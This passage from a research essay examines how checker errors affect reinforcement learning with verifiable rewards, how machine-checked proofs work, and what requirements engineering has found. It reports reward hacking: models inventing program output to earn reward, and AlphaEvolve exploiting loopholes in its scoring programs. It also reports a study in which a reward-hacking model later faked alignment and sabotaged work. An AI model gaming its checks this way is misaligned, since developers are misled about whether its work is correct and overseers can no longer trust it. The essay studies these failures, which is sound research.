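Taken literally, the theorem means that almost any error in a checker makes it possible for reward to rise while correctness falls. It doesn't establish how likely this is to happen in training. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict and stress that a hackable proxy may never be hacked. It is also unclear whether the mixtures a particular neural network can represent form the kind of set the theorem requires. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that the definition is too restrictive to separate reasonable proxies from bad ones, and that a useful definition should set a level of true reward below which hacking has occurred.

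*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theorem to errors in a simulated environment. If the set of policies is large enough, a simulation that differs from reality will rank some pair of them wrongly. The guarantee for finite sets doesn't apply to simulated environments, so limiting the model to a few policies may not help.

### Training with random errors

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much random error training can tolerate. They trained Qwen3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 374 MBPP problems and tested it on 90 others. In the main experiment, each time the model attempted a problem, they reversed the test results for the whole group of attempts with a fixed probability. At a probability of 10%, a group gets its correct weights nine times in ten and their opposites once in ten. The average weight is therefore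 80% of the correct one, the same factor as in the A and B example.

Without errors, the model's average score on the test problems rose from 0.487 before training to about 0.89. At error rates up to 20%, the score stayed within 1 point of the error-free result. It was 2 points lower at 30% and dropped substantially at 40% and above. The uncertainty is larger than the smaller differences. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Zhang cites the study as evidence that RLVR tolerates up to 15% of such errors with little loss. These figures are consistent with that, but Plesner and colleagues claim no general threshold.

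Reversing a whole group's results is a mild error because it preserves the comparison between attempts, with its sign changed. When the researchers reversed the results of individual attempts at a rate of 10%, the final score was 0.863, compared with 0.884 without errors. Reversing individual test results gave 0.852. Each setting had only two runs. Scattered errors might do more harm because of the weights they produce. If all eight attempts in a group are wrong and the scorer accepts one by accident, that attempt gets a weight of +2.65.

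Plesner and colleagues say that none of these errors represent persistent blind spots. Their second experiment comes closer to creating such blind spots, because a model read each program and predicted whether it would pass, instead of the tests being run. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score during training was 0.871, against 0.900 with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.704 and later fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct programs, but a larger share of the programs the smaller one accepted were wrong. They did one run per judge and did not identify any particular trick the trained model had learned.

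### Training with systematic errors

Egashira and colleagues deliberately built persistent errors into a checker. Their tasks were sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can score perfectly, so they could track each model's true accuracy throughout. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. With a perfect checker, both improved from roughly 20% correct to about 90%.

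| Error built into the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors at moderate rates | slower learning, similar final result |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | slower learning, similar final result |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | much slower learning |
| Accepts answers close to the right number | stops improving early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | stops improving early |
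| Accepts any answer containing "python" | falls to almost zero |

False negatives did limited damage because the models learned to avoid them. When the checker rejected answers in English, the Qwen model switched to Chinese, and the OLMo model added repetitive words that confused the language detector. Correct answers could then pass, and both models learned arithmetic. If the checker had rejected every correct answer on some topic, changing the form of the answers would not have helped.

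False positives did more damage, and how much depended on what other changes came with the accepted behaviour. Under the "Certainly" rule, the model put the word in front of mostly correct working. Under the "python" rule, it learned to write a piece of code and then invent its output. One response gave −33.054 for the sum above, whose answer is 79.637. The model had switched from a method that worked to one that didn't because both could earn full reward, but only the new one did so every time.

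The researchers then tested a range of three-word phrases on the OLMo model. The effect of accepting a phrase depended largely on how often the untrained model used it and whether answers containing it tended to be better or worse than average. Among phrases that went with worse answers, common ones caused collapse, while rare ones mostly faded away because the model had little chance to earn reward with them.

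The checker's error rate at the start predicted little about the results of training. One version accepted answers within a certain distance above or below the right number. A second accepted only those on one side, so it made fewer errors, but it led to worse results, especially for the OLMo model. Egashira and colleagues suggest that a one-sided error consistently pushes the model towards guessing too high or too low.

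When the perfect checker scored one training step in ten, the models that had stopped improving mostly caught up, but they kept the habits that the faulty checker rewarded. For the "python" rule, this only delayed the collapse, and preventing it required the perfect checker in every second step. In real training, the accurate scores would have to come from a source such as better tests or people's judgments.

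*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of checker errors and similarly concludes that the structure of an error matters more than its rate, though random errors can also lower final accuracy if the training budget is fixed. Developers can correct for errors if they know how often each kind occurs. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adjusts rewards using the rates of false positives and false negatives, and reports better reasoning under both artificial and real errors. But an adjustment based on overall rates can't separate A from B, because both still get the same adjusted reward.

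### A controlled comparison of leaky and hardened tests

Egashira and colleagues chose errors that were easy to learn, whereas Zhang tested errors that already existed in a public test suite. He trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 MBPP tasks in two versions that differed only in the tests that determined the reward. The leaky version used MBPP's original tests, and the hardened version used only the extra tests that Liu and colleagues had added. Each version had five runs of 400 steps.

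Zhang preregistered the comparison, fixing the main question, the analysis and the size of difference that would count as harm before seeing any results. He then tested the trained models on 292 programming problems they had not trained on, always scoring them with the extra tests.

- During training, the leaky tests gave 8.37 points more reward than the hardened tests.
- On the new problems, the model trained on hardened tests was 0.20 points better, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74.
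- The one-sided 95% upper limit on the difference was 0.75 points, half of the 1.5 points he had set as the margin.

The extra reward was therefore almost entirely measurement error. The leaky tests made the model look better during training without making it much worse at programming.

His other measurements suggest why. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The simple A and B model predicts a steady share if right and wrong programs mostly earn the same reward, because the reward then favors neither. The untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs. On the task with the largest persistent leak, all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different, so the model had not settled on one reliable trick.

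Some of the reward did favour wrong code. In about 12% of the groups with at least one pass, all the positive weight went to programs that failed the extra tests. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and classed 47.6% as really wrong. Most of the rest failed for other reasons, such as faults in the extra tests or inputs the task didn't allow. The share he classed as wrong was 68.8% under his first set of rules and fell as he excluded more of these cases.

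A check that takes little compute could have shown before training where most of the wrong rewards would occur. Zhang sampled answers from the untrained model and measured how often each task's original tests accepted a program that failed the extra ones. The ranking of tasks by this measure closely matched their ranking by wrongly rewarded programs during training, with a correlation of 0.80. On tasks the check flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others.

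Two other models, of 1.3 billion and 1 billion parameters, showed the same pattern during training. In further runs of 800 steps, there was no detectable growth in the share of wrongly rewarded programs, although the test on the smaller model was too weak to rule out a modest rise. On the new problems most exposed to leaks, the larger model did 1.6 points better after hardened training, but the smaller one did worse. Zhang treats these last results as exploratory.

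The comparison puts an upper limit on the average harm from this suite, for models of this size and training of this length. Zhang makes no claim beyond that scale, and the comparison is weak evidence about anything larger for three reasons. First, training raised the models' scores on the new problems by only about 2 points, so a loss of 0.75 points would still be about a third of the gain. Second, the hardened tests were themselves faulty, so the two versions differed less clearly. Third, the models were poor at finding exploits, and a stronger model may, as with Rajan's two attackers, discover reliable tricks that a 1.5-billion-parameter model never tries.

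### When a model learns to cheat

A wrong program that passes by accident affects how well the model does a task, but learning to exploit the checker deliberately, known as reward hacking, may affect how it behaves elsewhere. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarises 2025 findings on this from MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. Their model first learned about reward hacking from specially written documents, then learned to do it during reinforcement learning in the company's own coding environments. In unrelated tests, it later pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged work.

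Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, led by Sid Black, repeated Anthropic's work in 2026 with openly available models of 7 to 120 billion parameters on competitive programming tasks. The models consistently learned to hack their rewards, but signs of wider misbehaviour were inconsistent. The LessWrong post reports that when the model learned only through reinforcement learning, it hacked its rewards but did not seriously misbehave in other ways. The differences from Anthropic's results might come from the models, the environments or the preparation before training, and Anthropic's original environments are not public.

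A few examples of cheating in the training data can be enough to teach a model to cheat. Khalifa and Khan (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built an environment that records both whether an attempt passes the tests and whether its mathematics is correct. They first trained openly available models to imitate worked examples. When as few as 1% of the examples contained reward hacking, the models learned it, and reinforcement learning then made it more frequent and spread it to other kinds of task. Rajan's audit of the SWE-smith data found a share of wrong fixes above 1%, but those may be honest mistakes rather than reward hacking.

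The distinction between mistakes and cheating could explain why Zhang saw so little harm. He notes that his wrongly rewarded programs look like honest attempts and lack the cheating behind Anthropic's result. One of the three remedies that worked for MacDiarmid and colleagues, inoculation prompting, fits this explanation. It means telling the model during training that exploiting the checker is acceptable. The exploit still earns reward, but the model no longer learns it as something forbidden. The other two remedies were preventing the hacking and making the safety training more varied.

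## Whether a checker limits the model to its author's idea of correctness

Removing a checker's errors brings it closer to what its author wanted. But the author may have wanted too little, or may not know the best way to do the task. One can therefore argue that training against a checker never takes a model beyond the person who wrote it:

1. Training separates only behaviours that the checker scores differently.
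2. The checker draws only the distinctions that its author thought of.
3. So training can't take the model past its author's idea of correctness.

The first premise follows from how the weights work. If four of eight median functions pass, two of them clearly written and two barely readable, all four get a weight of +1.00, so the update doesn't favour the clear ones. Whether the second premise holds depends on the kind of checker and on what its author lacks.

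### What an author may lack

An author may be unable to solve the task, may be unable to recognise a solution, or may have an incomplete idea of what makes a solution good.

A person can write a checker for a task they cannot solve, because a checker need not contain a solution. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but checking the answer 83 and 97 takes one multiplication.

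Suppose the task is to fit two equal circles, as large as possible, inside a square with sides of length 1. The checker's author believes the circles should sit side by side, which gives a radius of 0.25. If the author stores 0.25 in an answer key, the checker will reject anything better. The author could instead write a program that takes the two centres the model proposes, computes each centre's distance to the nearest side and half the distance between the centres, and returns the smallest of these as the radius. Circles placed side by side would score 0.25, while circles in opposite corners, with centres 0.293 from the nearest sides, would score 0.293.

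The answer key limits the model to what its author could work out, as the wrong keys in FrontierMath did. The scoring program does not, because its author only had to know what makes one arrangement better than another. But the author has to include every requirement. If they forgot to require that the circles stay inside the square, the program would reward placing the centres miles apart.

Authors can also rely on a procedure to recognise a solution. For example, an author who can't follow a long proof can verify it with a proof checker. The need to recognise a solution limits training only when neither the author nor any procedure the author trusts can determine whether it is correct.

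The second premise therefore holds for answer keys and, to a large extent, for hand-written tests. A hand-written test can still draw distinctions its author didn't think of, though. A test that uses the numbers 6, 8 and 1 rejects the function that loses its sorted order by putting the numbers in a Python set, even if the test's author knows nothing about how Python stores sets. A test can also draw distinctions nobody wanted, such as by requiring a function name that the prompt never mentions. The premise is much weaker for proof checkers, compilers and measured running times, which apply a general rule to whatever the model produces.

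### Searches scored by a program

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, shows how far a scoring program can take a model beyond the program's author. The user supplies the scoring program and a simple starting program. A language model then repeatedly writes variations on the better programs found so far, and the scoring program runs each one for a fixed time and scores it. The language model's weights don't change, so this isn't training. But the system also selects by score, so if a checker limits a model to its author's idea of correctness, AlphaEvolve should have the same limit.

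In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including Terence Tao (2025), tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solutions in most cases and improved on them in several. Preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average. They think experts using traditional methods could probably have matched some of the improvements, but with more work on each problem.

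One problem is to find the smallest set of points in a finite grid that contains a line in every direction. The scoring program measured the size of each proposed set on many large grids. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a family of sets slightly smaller than the best previously known. A second AI system, Deep Think, proved a formula for their size, and a third, AlphaProof, turned that proof into one that Lean could check. In four dimensions, the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, and there was no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes, so the mathematicians had to check the proof by hand.

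The same study found flaws in its own scoring programs. AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in them instead of finding real solutions, which Georgiev and colleagues call a "cheating phenomenon". Some loopholes arose because a program checked a condition at a limited number of points when it had to hold everywhere. For example, a program might check that a function is never negative by testing it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function (x − 0.1)(x − 0.2) would pass, since it is zero at 0.1 and 0.2 and positive at the other test points, but it equals −0.0025 at 0.15. Other loopholes came from using cheap language models as part of the scoring. In some cases the search also drifted towards trivial solutions, and the mathematicians had to redesign the scoring to avoid them.

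The scoring also affected how quickly the search progressed. For a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch each other, the search was faster and more successful with a score based on the distances between cylinders than with a count of touching pairs. The distance-based score rewards a near miss more than a distant one. Neither score requires the author to know the solution, but the distance-based score took more understanding of the problem.

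AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert in the problem. In one case, it found only modest constructions until the mathematicians told it that a better size was possible, after which it improved at once and eventually reached that size. An author can get an answer from this method without being able to solve the task, but knowing more about the task usually leads to a better answer.

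*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which also uses AlphaEvolve, describes the remaining human work as designing programs "whose scores genuinely reflect the intended mathematics", interpreting the results and proving general statements. According to *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), AlphaEvolve has also worked on scheduling in data centres, simplifying circuits and making language model training more efficient. A program can measure results in all of these areas, and the method doesn't extend to fields without an evaluator.

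### Machine-checked proofs

A proof checker avoids most of these loopholes, because it applies fixed logical rules to every step. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced that an internal version of the company's Astra model had solved ten open problems. Quartz (2026) reported that each had been unsolved for at least ten years. People worked with the model to prepare its arguments as manuscripts, and the model then wrote a formal version of each in Lean. Quartz reported that none of the ten proofs contains the word "sorry", which Lean lets a user write in place of an unproved step.

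Lean could check the solutions to these problems without anyone who worked on Lean needing to know how to solve them. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had attempted without success, a number that matters for judging how reliable the model is. But one checked proof of an open problem is enough to refute the claim that a checker can accept only solutions its author could have found.

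These proofs are weaker evidence about training. The model found the arguments first and wrote the Lean versions afterwards, so Lean confirmed the results but didn't guide the search. The announcement doesn't establish how much of the model's ability came from training against proof checkers.

When a proof has no formal version, people have to judge whether it is correct. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, ten research-level problems posed by leading specialists. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

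Someone still has to state what a formal proof should prove. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) mentions the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to formalise a recent theorem by Peter Scholze. A team of expert mathematicians took a month to translate just the statement of its key intermediate theorem into Lean.

Tan's own experiments show what happens when the specification is weak. He trained openly available models to write programs in Dafny and rewarded them when Dafny could verify the program against a formal specification. The share of verified programs rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but some of the programs exploited gaps in the specifications without doing what the task intended, like the function that always returns an empty list. Tan removed the tasks with weak specifications, and in a later run that also let the model revise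 its work after seeing Dafny's messages, the share rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The two runs used different tasks and training set-ups, so the difference between 58.1% and 31.1% doesn't measure how much of the first result came from exploiting gaps. Both runs used the same verifier, so the flaw was in the specifications people had given it.

With a proof checker, the model isn't limited by the author's ability to solve a problem or recognise a solution, but it is still limited by any gaps in the author's idea of what the program should do.

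### How wrong answers that pass limit repeated attempts

A checker can let a model keep trying until an answer passes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that false positives limit what this can achieve, however many attempts the model makes.

Suppose that on a certain kind of task, 30% of a model's answers are right, 10% are wrong but pass the tests, and 60% fail them. The model stops at the first answer that passes.

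| Maximum attempts | Returns a right answer | Returns a wrong answer | Returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 48.0% | 16.0% | 36.0% |
| 5 | 69.2% | 23.1% | 7.8% |
| 10 | 74.5% | 24.8% | 0.6% |
| Unlimited | 75.0% | 25.0% | 0% |

Three of every four accepted answers are right, and more attempts can't change that ratio, so a stronger model that is right 80% of the time on its first attempt will always beat this one. The 80% ceiling on training in the example of programs A and B has the same cause.

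If wrong answers do a lot of harm, the best number of attempts may be small or even zero. In the example, if a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, an accepted answer is worth 0.75 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.25 on average, so it would be better not to try.

Stroebl and colleagues measured how often the HumanEval and MBPP tests accept wrong answers. They used the original tests to accept or reject answers, then used extended tests built by Liu and colleagues to check whether the accepted answers were right. Weaker models had more false positives among their accepted answers. In many cases, a weaker model with unlimited attempts would still have been less accurate than GPT-4o with one attempt. When the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the reward for a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared. Models solved the easy tasks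 within a few attempts, and on the hard tasks that remained, an accepted answer was more likely to be wrong.

These results show that weak tests limit a model, but they don't show that the limit is the test author's idea of correctness. If it were, the same tests would hold every model to the same level, but stronger models passed them with more correct answers. The limit depends on both the gaps in the tests and the mistakes a particular model makes.

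*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that stronger models' wrong answers pass fixed checks more often. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding, which measures something different. Suppose a weak model gets 40 of 100 answers right and 6 of its 60 wrong answers pass, while a strong model gets 90 right and 3 of its 10 wrong answers pass. The strong model's mistakes are three times as likely to pass (30% against 10%), but only 3% of its accepted answers are wrong, compared with 13% for the weak one. A strong model's remaining errors are the ones its checker is worst at catching, so *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* recommends remeasuring a checker's error rates whenever the model changes.

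Answer keys have a similar weakness. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic scoring of mathematical answers with manual checking. Scores from both methods generally rose as models made more attempts, but the gap between them persisted, and harder problems had more false positives. Stroebl and colleagues expect no such ceiling with a proof checker, since every proof it accepts is right. If the checker rejects some correct proofs, the model can usually try again.

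### Code that passes the tests but falls short

A checker may correctly test everything its author thought of and still omit something that matters. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions probably pass the unit tests, but some of them make better design trade-offs. Tests that check only a program's behavior can't reward the better design.

The most direct evidence on this comes from *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code. METR asked four maintainers of projects used in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by five AI models as they would review ordinary contributions. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The reviewers also judged 47 of the original human patches, without knowing which patches were written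 by humans and which by AI.

The reviewers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had merged all of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this correction, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test pass rates, and about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the correction, the gap was 35 points.

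The reviewers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code, which means the tests had accepted incorrect work. They rejected others that worked but were badly written or didn't follow the project's conventions. This second group is most relevant to the claim that a checker limits the model, because even thorough tests of the program's behaviour would accept those patches.

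Models with similar test scores can differ in the quality of their code. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

METR doesn't conclude that the models can't write acceptable code. The models had one attempt each, while human programmers usually revise after a review, and METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the complaints. If so, the models already had some of the skill their code lacked, but training hadn't led them to use it by default. The study also covers only three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and its newest model dates from 2025.

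The 68% figure means that maintainers rejected about a third of the changes their own projects had accepted, so even experts on the same project don't seem to share one complete idea of good code that a checker could be measured against.

People can sometimes write a checker for a quality they notice in review. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, a company that makes a coding agent. More than 20 maintainers of well-known projects spent over 40 hours on each task, deciding what a change must do for them to accept it. One task asks for a function, `LOG_WARNING`, that all of a program's warnings must use. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and sent the others straight to the error stream, where programs print error messages.

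The user sees the same text either way. But if someone later redirects `LOG_WARNING` to a file, the first line will go to the file and the rest will still go to the error stream. In the benchmark, this is a reason to reject the change. A test could in principle catch the mistake by redirecting `LOG_WARNING` and checking where each line ends up, but only if the test's author had thought of it.

When Cognition released the benchmark in June 2026, Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on the full set of 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. A solution scores zero if it breaks any requirement the maintainers consider essential. Cognition built the benchmark and ran the comparison itself, and some criteria rely on a model's judgment of quality.

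An author's incomplete idea of good work therefore limits only the current version of a checker, because the author can learn from what models produce and improve it. The Qwen Team go further in *The Verification Horizon*, arguing that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves, because the model either exploits the reward or reaches a point where the reward no longer distinguishes better work from worse. Developers would then have to keep improving the checker alongside the model.

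### Whether training improves what nobody checks

A defender of RLVR can reply that skills learned under a narrow check also improve qualities the check ignores. Suppose a model writes four clear functions and four unclear ones, and clear code is more likely to be correct. Rewarding correct functions will then tend to favor clear ones too.

| Style | Pass | Fail | Sum of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
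| Clear | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| Unclear | 1 | 3 | −2 |

If half the attempts pass, each pass gets a weight of +1 and each fail −1. Two passing attempts get the same weight whatever their style, but if clear code passes more often, training makes it more likely, even though the tests don't measure style. Once the model passes every time, whether or not its code is clear, the tests no longer give clear code an advantage.

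Stroebl and colleagues offer some evidence that correct code also tends to have better style. They asked models to follow simple conventions for naming, comments and length. Answers that passed only the original tests followed these conventions less well than answers that also passed the extended tests. A checker that rejects more wrong answers would therefore tend to select more readable code. But the study examined answers from already-trained models and didn't test whether training on correctness improves style. These conventions are also much simpler than the design problems that maintainers complain about.

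Zhang's comparison is closer to a direct test. The models he trained on the leaky tests did only slightly worse on the stricter tests than those he trained on the stricter ones, as one would expect if the skill generalises. But neither kind of training improved the models much, so there was little learning to generalise.

Improvement after training doesn't always come from what the checker rewards. Zhang cites a finding by Shao and colleagues that random rewards, which contain no information about correctness, produced large gains on a mathematics benchmark because of a bias in how GRPO caps each update. A rise in some unchecked quality is therefore weak evidence that the model learned it from the checker, unless the experiment includes a comparison that rules out such effects.

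METR's results show code quality improving between some generations of models. Most of the progress from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, while the number of tasks that passed the tests rose only from 60 to 63. Test-based training may have generalised to code quality, but Anthropic may also have trained the newer model on people's preferences or other measures of quality, and METR's data can't separate these explanations.

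Skills may also carry over poorly from one kind of task to another. One founder of a company that builds environments told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but don't transfer as well to other abilities. This is the impression of one person who sells environments. A controlled experiment would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with tests alone and one with tests plus a score for design, then have maintainers review the code of both without knowing which model wrote it.

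## What requirements engineering found about writing correct specifications

People wrote specifications for other people long before they wrote them for training runs. Requirements engineering is the part of software development where a team works out and writes down what a system must do. Zave and Jackson's account of requirements, domain knowledge and specifications comes from this field. Requirements do much the same job as a checker, because programmers work towards them and testers compare the result with them. If skilled engineers often got requirements wrong, that supports the premise that correct checkers are hard to write.

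In *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering*, Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues (2016) call the field's evidence particularly weak and say that conventional wisdom dominates. They also note that a well-known survey of failed projects, the Standish Group's Chaos Report, has serious design flaws. Records of faults are more reliable, because engineers compile them while a project is running and have to explain each fault to fix it.

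### Errors found while testing two spacecraft

In *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, Robyn Lutz (1993), of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, examined errors in the software of two planetary missions, Voyager and Galileo. Engineers had found these errors during integration and system testing, when they run the parts of the system together. She concentrated on those with potentially significant or catastrophic effects, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo. For each one she asked what was wrong in the program, what human mistake had caused it, and what in the project's way of working had made that mistake likely.

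The faults in the programs were of four kinds:

- behavioural faults, where the software did something other than what the requirements asked (52% of the Voyager errors and 47% of the Galileo errors);
- operating faults, where the software left out something it needed to do, often a check that incoming data were reasonable;
- conditional faults, nearly always a wrong value in a condition or limit;
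- interface faults, where the software interacted wrongly with another part of the system.

Conditional faults were especially dangerous, and 73% of them were safety-related. A checker contains many values where these faults can occur, such as how far an answer may be from the right number.

Most of the human mistakes behind the first three kinds concerned the requirements. Engineers had misunderstood a requirement or failed to recognise that it existed, and nearly half of these safety-related errors involved a requirement that nobody had identified. Interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between the programmers and the systems engineers. The programmers often lacked documents describing how the hardware behaved, so they worked from wrong assumptions about it.

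Lutz and her colleague Inés Mikulski later summarised the earlier study in *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*. They wrote that critical errors had two leading causes: engineers misunderstood the software's interfaces with the rest of the system, and the documented requirements differed from the actual ones.

The sample is somewhat biased towards this conclusion. Errors found in system testing had already survived the programmers' own tests. Those tests compare the code with what the programmer believes the requirement to be, so they catch coding slips but not mistaken beliefs about the requirement. Requirements problems probably made up a smaller share of all the errors the programmers made. The late errors are still the relevant ones for checkers, because they remain after people have thoroughly tested software against a faulty idea of what it should do.

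### Requirements discovered after launch

Spacecraft engineers kept discovering requirements after the software was in use. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, object to the common phrase "requirements elicitation" because it suggests that a good process can reveal every requirement early. They read 463 anomaly reports from the testing of the twin Mars Exploration Rovers and 189 of the most critical reports from seven spacecraft in flight. Engineers file these reports whenever software does something they don't expect, whether or not the behavior is a fault.

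They looked for two kinds of discovery. In one, the report revealed a requirement, or a connection between requirements, that nobody had recognised. In the other, the software did what it was supposed to do, and the person who filed the report had misunderstood it.

| What the report revealed | How the project responded | Rover testing (463 reports) | After launch (189 critical reports) |
|---|---|---|---|
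| New requirement | changed the software | 46 | 11 |
| New requirement | changed the operating procedure | 3 | 7 |
| Misunderstanding | changed the documentation | 5 | 3 |
| Misunderstanding | changed nothing | 26 | 4 |
| Total | | 80 (17%) | 25 (13%) |

Most anomalies therefore had other causes. But new requirements accounted for 46 (21%) of the 218 rover reports that the project resolved by changing the flight software, and for 11 (25%) of the 44 after launch.

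In testing, the new requirements mostly came from subtle dependencies between components. For example, one component had to wait for a motor to finish its first movement before starting. Of the 11 cases after launch, four compensated for hardware that had failed or worn, such as a damaged solar array that couldn't open correctly, and seven dealt with rare events. On one spacecraft, a cloud of debris temporarily blinded the instruments that worked out its position, and engineers then required the software to cope with similar events.

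Many of these were not careless omissions. Lutz and Mikulski's *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution* examines changes in requirements that followed anomalies in flight, and traces such changes to degrading hardware and rare situations. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the domain knowledge had stopped being true or had never covered the case. More careful wording of the specification would not have helped. NASA recommends running flight software with real sensors and under abnormal conditions to find logic that is missing because nobody anticipated the situation.

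In 31 of the 80 rover cases, the tester had misunderstood the software, which was behaving as required. One tester thought a data channel reported a counter's current value, but it reported the highest value the counter had reached. Resetting the counter left the reported value unchanged, which looked like a fault. The fault-protection software needed the highest value, so the behaviour was correct. An automatic check based on the tester's expectation would have rejected correct software.

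Sometimes the choice of words caused the trouble. On one spacecraft, "deploy" meant closing an instrument's cover and "stow" meant opening it. Anyone who wrote a test from the ordinary meanings would have tested for the opposite of what each command did.

The 2004 figures include many of the earlier reports, so the two studies aren't independent. The testing reports all come from one project, and spacecraft software is unusual. Some evidence suggests that requirements cause trouble in other software too. Lutz and Mikulski cite a study by Lauesen and Vinter of 200 defect reports on a product a few months after its release. About half involved requirements, most often missing ones. Lutz and Mikulski also cite a study of an inventory system that had only ten severe faults after release across 13 versions, but that study didn't look at causes.

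### What practitioners report

The NaPiRE (Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering) survey collected complete answers from 228 companies in ten countries in 2014 and 2015. Méndez Fernández and colleagues gave each respondent a list of 21 problems and asked which five were most critical in their own projects, and which had been a major cause of a project's failure.

| Problem | Named among the five most critical | Named as a cause of project failure |
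|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or hidden requirements | 109 (48%) | 43 |
| Poor communication between the team and the customer | 93 (41%) | 45 |
| Changing goals, processes or requirements | 76 (33%) | 39 |
| Requirements too abstract to have one meaning | 76 (33%) | 28 |
| Not enough time | 72 (32%) | 24 |

Respondents named incomplete requirements about twice as often as they would have by picking five of the 21 problems at random, which would put each problem on 24% of the lists. Incomplete requirements were also among the top three problems in every group of companies, small or large, whether they planned projects in detail or used agile methods, which develop software in short steps with frequent feedback. The 30 small agile companies named this problem more often (60%) than companies overall, even though agile methods might seem to make complete requirements unnecessary.

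Respondents gave many different causes for incomplete requirements. The two most common, weak qualifications and lack of experience among the people responsible for requirements, each made up only about 9% of the causes. Across all the problems, the most common explanation was lack of time, given by 42 companies. Twenty said that the customer doesn't know what he wants. One respondent complained, "Customer is busy and skips meetings."

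These answers record what people believe about their projects. A respondent who blames the requirements for a failure may be right, or may be shielding the programmers from blame. The list of problems was fixed in advance, and its categories overlap, since respondents named poor communication with the customer both as a problem and as a cause of other problems. Nobody counted the requirements missing from any document. The respondents took part by invitation, 74 of the 228 were in Brazil, and Méndez Fernández and colleagues say they can't estimate how representative the companies are. The survey shows that practitioners in many kinds of company regard incomplete requirements as a leading problem, but not how often requirements are incomplete or how much the gaps cost.

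### Faults in software that came with a proof

A proof can guarantee that a program meets its specification, but the specification or the proof's assumptions can still be wrong. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for faults in three programs whose central parts had machine-checked proofs of correctness: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each program keeps copies of the same data in agreement across several computers, which is difficult because messages can get lost, arrive twice or arrive out of order.

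The researchers read the code, ran it while disturbing the network and file system, and checked whether known bugs in other systems also occurred in these. They found 16 bugs.

| Where | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | doesn't guarantee that a repeated request takes effect only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | a tool can approve an incorrect program |
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | a server accepts the same message twice |
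| Verified protocols | 0 | – |

One of the bugs in Chapar shows how a program that has been proved correct can still give wrong answers. Chapar is supposed to guarantee that anyone who can see an effect can also see its cause.

1. Ann writes "NA" under the heading *key*, then replaces it with "Request".
2. Bob reads "Request" and writes "Reply" under another heading.
3. The network delivers Ann's first message to a third server a second time. The server applies it again, so *key* goes back to "NA".
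4. Carol, who uses that server, reads Bob's "Reply", then looks up *key* and finds "NA". She sees the answer to a request that, as far as she can tell, nobody made.

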